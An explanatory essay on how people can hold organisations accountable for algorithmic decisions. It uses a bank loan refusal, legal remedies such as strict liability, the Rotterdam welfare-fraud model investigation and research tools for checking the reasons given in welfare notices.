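| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since August 2026, but perhaps not usable until December 2027 |
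| Colorado's 2026 law | A description of the system's role, correction of wrong data and, where reasonable, human review | Decisions from January 2027, unless the court delays it |
| US credit law | The specific reasons for the refusal | Now |
| Discrimination law | A remedy for unlawful treatment, if she can prove her case | Now |

None of the four explanation rules requires the bank to tell her that it refuses more women than men, or why. Colorado's older privacy law goes a little further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it requires organisations that profile people for certain important decisions to disclose whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. Knowing that the system had been evaluated would not tell her the results.

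She might learn more by suing for discrimination. If the law she relies on covers indirect discrimination, and she can show that penalising part-time work puts women at a disadvantage, the bank will have to justify the penalty. It might do so by showing that part-time workers repay less often. It would not have to explain why more women work part-time or say whether past discrimination had lowered their incomes.

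Colorado requires developers to tell their customers about a system's known limitations and risks. If this rule had covered the health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness (Colorado exempts most of the health sector), the manufacturer would have had a serious limitation to disclose only if it had compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health. Without that comparison, it could truthfully have reported that it knew of no such limitation.

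## What does accountability need besides understanding?

A bank can accurately explain why it refused a loan and still not change its decision. To get the loan, or compensation for losing it, the applicant needs a forum that can make the bank act. We can see how much this matters by following one mistake through four situations, which differ in whether anyone understands the model and whether the forum has power over the bank.

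### One mistake, four outcomes

Suppose a credit bureau confuses a loan applicant's file with a stranger's and adds three late payments to her record. The bank's model refuses her because of those payments, though the bank would have approved her with her correct record. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, which costs her an extra £900.

| | The forum can order a remedy | The forum has no power |
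|---|---|---|
| People understand the model | An ombudsman sees that the late payments cost her the loan, traces them to the bureau and orders the bank to pay her £900 | A consumer group reaches the same conclusion and publishes it, and the bank does nothing |
| Nobody understands the model | A court can make the bank pay, if the law lets her win without showing how the model works | She has neither an explanation nor a remedy |

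The consumer group understands the refusal as well as the ombudsman does. Its article might embarrass the bank into paying, but if the bank ignores it, the applicant will know why they were refused and still be £900 poorer.

If someone sues a bank over a decision based on a model nobody understands, her chances depend on what she has to prove. Under a rule based on fault, she has to show that the bank was careless, which is difficult if it followed ordinary practice and nobody can say how its model used late payments. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain harms even if they took every reasonable care. Many legal systems apply this rule to people who keep dangerous animals, so a tiger's owner must pay for injuries it causes even if the cage was well built.

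Suppose the law made lenders strictly liable for refusals that resulted from wrong data. The applicant would still have to prove the error, her loss and the connection between them, but she could do all this without understanding the model. The court could order the bank to run it again with the correct file. If the model now approves her, the late payments caused the refusal, and the bank owes her £900. (The strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend is a moral duty to give reasons. Strict liability is a legal duty to pay, and a bank could meet it without giving any.)

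The mixed-up file is an easy case because everyone can agree the data were wrong. If the data were right but the model underestimated her chance of repaying, she would have to prove that she would have repaid a loan she never received. Strict liability therefore suits factual errors and broken rules better than poor predictions.

Strict liability also gives the bank a reason to prevent mistakes, but only if people claim. Suppose the bank makes 200 such mistakes a year, at £900 each, and could catch half of them by spending £50,000 on data checks. If everyone claims, the mistakes cost the bank £180,000, and the checks save £90,000. If one person in 20 claims, the mistakes cost £9,000, and the checks save £4,500. Most of the people the bank refused wouldn't know that a stranger's late payments were in their files, so strict liability works much better alongside a duty to tell people what data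 the bank used.

### Why disclosure falls short

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford criticise the idea that being able to see a system is enough to know how it works and govern it. They set out ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure may have no connection to power, so a harmful practice can continue in public. Another is that systems change, so an accurate account of last year's model may be wrong about this year's. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) adds a point close to Bovens's, that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

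Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. With machine learning, the code may show only how the model learned, not the rule it arrived at. And a bank can prove some things about its model while keeping it secret. One tool is a cryptographic commitment:

c = H(m, s)

Here m is the model, s is a long random number that the bank keeps secret, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Finding a different model that gives the same c is also practically impossible. The bank publishes c before it makes any decisions. If an applicant later complains, a court can ask for m and s in private, recompute c and confirm that the bank hasn't swapped the model.

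The bank could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the applicant that the committed model refuses someone with her data, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also prove that the model doesn't take her sex as an input.

Kroll and colleagues call the result procedural regularity, which means an organisation applies its announced rules the same way in every case. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the rules good policy. The bank that penalises part-time work could pass both tests, and so could the bank with the mixed-up file, because its model processed the stranger's late payments correctly.

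Selbst and Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that someone who knows exactly what a rule is may still not know why it is the rule. To judge whether a penalty for part-time work is justified, a forum needs to know what the bank was trying to predict, which data it chose and what alternatives it tried. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document these decisions as they make them.

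In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people more than explanation. They also owe them proper consideration, both in forming beliefs about them and in acting on those beliefs. On this view, a bank that never considered whether part-time work matters has failed the applicant, and a clear letter explaining the decision afterwards cannot make up for it. The argument also counts against opaque models, because a bank that doesn't know what its model relied on may be unable to tell whether it gave her proper consideration.

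### Can a forum judge what it doesn't understand?

Power without understanding can also do harm. In the strict liability case, the bank pays for the credit bureau's mistake. If nobody traces the late payments, the bureau will keep sending the wrong file to other lenders. A court that cannot tell a sound refusal from an unsound one may side with the more persuasive party, or blame the person closest to the decision, such as the loan officer who pressed the button. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) cites Ewuoso's argument that doctors cannot be completely accountable for decisions they make with opaque AI, because accountability requires control over a decision and awareness of its consequences.

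This objection is convincing about blame and repair. It is less convincing about compensation, since the court in the example learned what it needed by running the model twice. To decide who should finally bear the cost, the court would need to know where the late payments came from, and the bank's records could show that even if nobody understood its model. A forum often most needs to understand what people did before and after the model ran.

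Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, write that interpretability is necessary but not sufficient for accountability in legal settings. But they also say their method for checking an agency's reasons works the same way whether a predictive model or a fixed set of rules produced the decision. This second claim supports a narrower requirement, that somebody give reasons a forum can check.

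### When several organisations contribute

In the example, the bureau supplied the data, a software firm built the model, and the bank chose the cut-off and sent the letter. Each can blame the others. Bagave and colleagues describe a debate over whether to divide responsibility among such contributors or have them share it.

The difference matters if one of those responsible cannot pay. Suppose a court finds the bureau 60% responsible for the £900 loss, the bank 30% and the software firm 10%. If each pays only its own share and the bureau has gone bankrupt, the applicant gets £360. If each is liable for the whole amount, she can collect all £900 from the bank, which must then recover what it can from the others. The second rule protects her better and gives the bank a reason to choose its suppliers carefully, but it could be hard on a software firm that was only slightly at fault.

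Bagave and colleagues favour joint accountability, partly because it discourages scapegoating. They mean cooperation between the people who build medical AI and those who use it, not a rule for paying damages.

Dividing the cost of a failure does not show anyone what to fix. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure in overseeing AI agents, and responsibility lies in a different place for each. Here is how they might loosely apply to a bank.

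| Failure | Example | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The bank's policy penalises part-time work for no good reason | The managers who set the policy |
| Translation | The policy ignores late payments over five years old, but the developer builds a model that counts them | The developer |
| Compliance | The system approves loans above a limit that its instructions set | The developer, and the bank if it skipped its tests |
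| Inspection | Refusals of women double in a month and nobody looks into it | The bank's reviewers |

To tell these failures apart, an investigator needs records of which version of the model ran, what data it received, who supplied that data, and who approved the cut-off. It also helps to name one person who approved the system and has the authority to switch it off. Otherwise, everyone involved may truthfully say that someone else made the decision.

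Records are of little use if only the bank examines them. Kroll and colleagues point out that discrimination shows up only across many people, so refused applicants can't find it by checking their own cases. They also note that someone who benefits when an official bends the rules has no reason to complain. An independent auditor can compare decisions across many applicants and check those that improperly favored someone.

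An auditor may find a decisive fault without understanding the model. The Dutch town of Nissewaard used a supplier's algorithm to look for welfare fraud. According to a government answer published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the research organisation TNO found it hard to check whether the supplier met requirements such as transparency. TNO also found that the program gave different results for the same input, and the town stopped using it.

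People also need a way to appeal while a decision can still be undone. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reproduce the record of a hearing about CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. On 30 June 2020, San Diego County told a man that his benefits would end on 31 July because his income was too high. He asked for a hearing on 6 July and kept receiving benefits until the decision, accepting that he might have to repay them if he lost. The hearing took place in September and he lost, but if the county had been wrong, he would not have gone without food money while he waited for the decision.

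A bank that has refused someone a loan will not lend to her while it considers her appeal. By the time she wins, she may have lost the house she wanted to buy, and compensation may be the only remedy left.

### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's welfare model, which the consulting firm Accenture helped build, shows what different kinds of access can reveal. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to score welfare recipients on their risk of committing fraud or breaking other rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Unlike Amsterdam's readable model, Rotterdam's combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions and corrected errors left by the trees before it. The model used 315 features, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

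In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material to test the model. Of the dozens of public bodies they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them a model file. The city refused to release the training data, but then sent charts of the data as a web page, and the reporters found the real records in the page's code. The first full public account of the model came six years after its launch, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023).

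Each kind of material revealed something different.

| Material | What the reporters learned from it |
|---|---|
| Source code | The city had a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, and confirmed that it had not used it |
| Performance reports | The model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection |
| Model file | Changing only a person's recorded gender from man to woman raised the average score by almost 0.02 |
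| Training data | It contained 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched the city's welfare population |

In random checks, the city had found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to that rate, 1,000 investigations would find a breach in about 315 cases instead of 210, and 685 people would still go through an investigation that found no breach.

The result for gender is a good argument for access to the model. Among the real people in the data, women scored only 0.01 higher than men on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference nearly doubled when the reporters changed only gender, because other characteristics of the women in the data had lowered their scores. Comparing the real people's scores without access to the model would have understated how much it penalised women for their gender.

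Small penalties could also add up. The model flagged people more than five times as often when the reporters gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a struggling migrant mother as when they gave everyone the opposite characteristics. Some of these invented people may have had combinations of features that rarely occur in real life, which is also a problem with partial dependence plots. The reporters repeated their tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

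The reporters had the whole model, but Rotterdam withheld the results of the past investigations, so nobody outside the city government could calculate whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Amsterdam answered the same question about its own model with simple counts.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have noticed the danger before launch just by reading the list of features in the light of Dutch welfare history. For example, in 2021 the city removed the feature that recorded whether someone was a woman. It kept a mother's age at the birth of her first child, which had been slightly more important to the model (11.2 against 9.9, where the most important feature scores 100). A feature that applies only to mothers can obviously reveal who is a woman.

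This type of review is cheap, and officials can do it before anyone gets hurt. But a list of features doesn't show how strongly each one affects people or in which direction. The reporters found, for instance, that whether someone was single made little difference, though it sounds important.

### What changed, and for whom

The city had stopped using the model before the journalists published their full analysis. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had examined it in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The auditors found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that nobody could trace how officials had settled the ethical questions about this one. They warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. They also found that recipients could not properly see the algorithm's role in selecting them, which made their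 selection hard to contest.

The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations and suspended the model in the middle of that year. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* links the suspension to the audit, while the city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had found a bias it could not remove. Both the audit and the tests may have contributed. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city dropped the model after the journalists' article in 2023, but their table gives 2021 as the end of its use.

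The auditors seem to have had more effect with less access to the model. One likely reason is that they had an official role and reported to a city council that could demand a response. In April 2021 the trade union FNV (2021) complained that the response lacked urgency, and that the city was treating people with reading difficulties as suspects instead of helping them with their paperwork.

Rotterdam then set rules for its algorithms and created a public register. The audit office's follow-up review in 2024 was milder but still critical. Gemeente.nu reports that the register listed 20 algorithms that September, while the auditors had found more than 60 that might be risky. The auditors also objected that officials were making ethical choices that belonged to elected politicians.

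*Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025), a framework proposed to Rotterdam's city council, addresses several of these gaps. It makes each alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for the algorithms in their own policy area, and requires officials to consider not using an algorithm at all. High-risk uses need an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights, and high-risk AI systems must also keep logs. The city would record the name of the official in charge of each algorithm in its internal register, so a resident might still have to ask who that is.

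These measures may protect future recipients, but they don't compensate anyone for a past mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that from 2018 the city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. Some of those people may have been ineligible. Someone would have to reopen the cases to find those who were eligible, and the city would have to repay the benefits it wrongly withheld. Anyone can now explore the model on the website *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, which makes it easier to understand than most algorithms, but that doesn't repay a person who wrongly lost benefits in 2019.

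### Explanations that people can appeal against

Some recent proposals judge an explanation by whether it helps someone challenge a decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations fail this test because anyone who disputes one is disputing an approximation of the model. This criticism applies to methods such as LIME, but not to a counterfactual that comes from running the model itself, which is a fact about the model. The applicant with the mixed-up file could win her case with such a counterfactual.

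Leonelli proposes instead moving the reasoning out of the language model. Experts would first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts with probabilities for how they depend on one another. For a benefit claim, the facts might include income, employment and residence. A language model would read the documents and propose values for these facts, the network would calculate the result, and a language model would put it into words.

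Suppose a claim fails because the network gives only a 30% probability that the claimant lives in the country. The record shows that the language model left out her lease, and that with the lease the probability would be 90%. She can challenge that one step. Leonelli presents the design as a research agenda and identifies this step, the translation from language into the network's terms, as its most uncertain part.

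Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a working system and tested it. It checks whether the reason in a welfare notice could legally support the decision:

1. A language model translates each rule in California's CalFresh regulations into logic, for example "if income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible".
2. It translates the agency's stated reason in the same way, and the system adds the facts of the case.
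3. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it lists the rules involved.

In the San Diego case, the solver found that the man's income was a coherent reason for ending his benefits. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and named the income rule.

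They did this with 50 real cases and 50 reversed copies. The system classified about 98% of them correctly but was less accurate at identifying which rule was at fault. Its F1 score, which would be 1 if it listed all the right rules and no others, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If the right rule was always on the list, a score of 0.51 means that about one in three of the listed rules was right, which could still save a lawyer time.

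The reversed cases were very easy, however. No agency is likely to write that it has approved someone because their income is too high. Real notices go wrong in subtler ways, as the San Diego case illustrates. The hearing record lists two monthly income limits for a person living alone: $1,354, and a special limit of $2,082 for some households. The county used the lower limit, whereas the researchers' worked example uses the higher one. The man's income was $2,678, above both limits, so the choice made no difference to him. But it could decide the case for someone with $1,700, who could not tell from a notice reading only "income exceeds the limit" which limit the county had applied.

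The man's actual complaint was that someone had told him his unemployment benefits would not count as income. A program that compares the notice with the regulations cannot find out whether his complaint was true or what the county should do about it, so he needed a hearing where he could raise it.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla have not tried the system in a working agency. A harder test would check whether the system could tell notices that hearing officers had already rejected from notices they had upheld. Researchers could then give its results to a random half of the people who appeal, and see whether that half wins more often than the other half when the agency was wrong.
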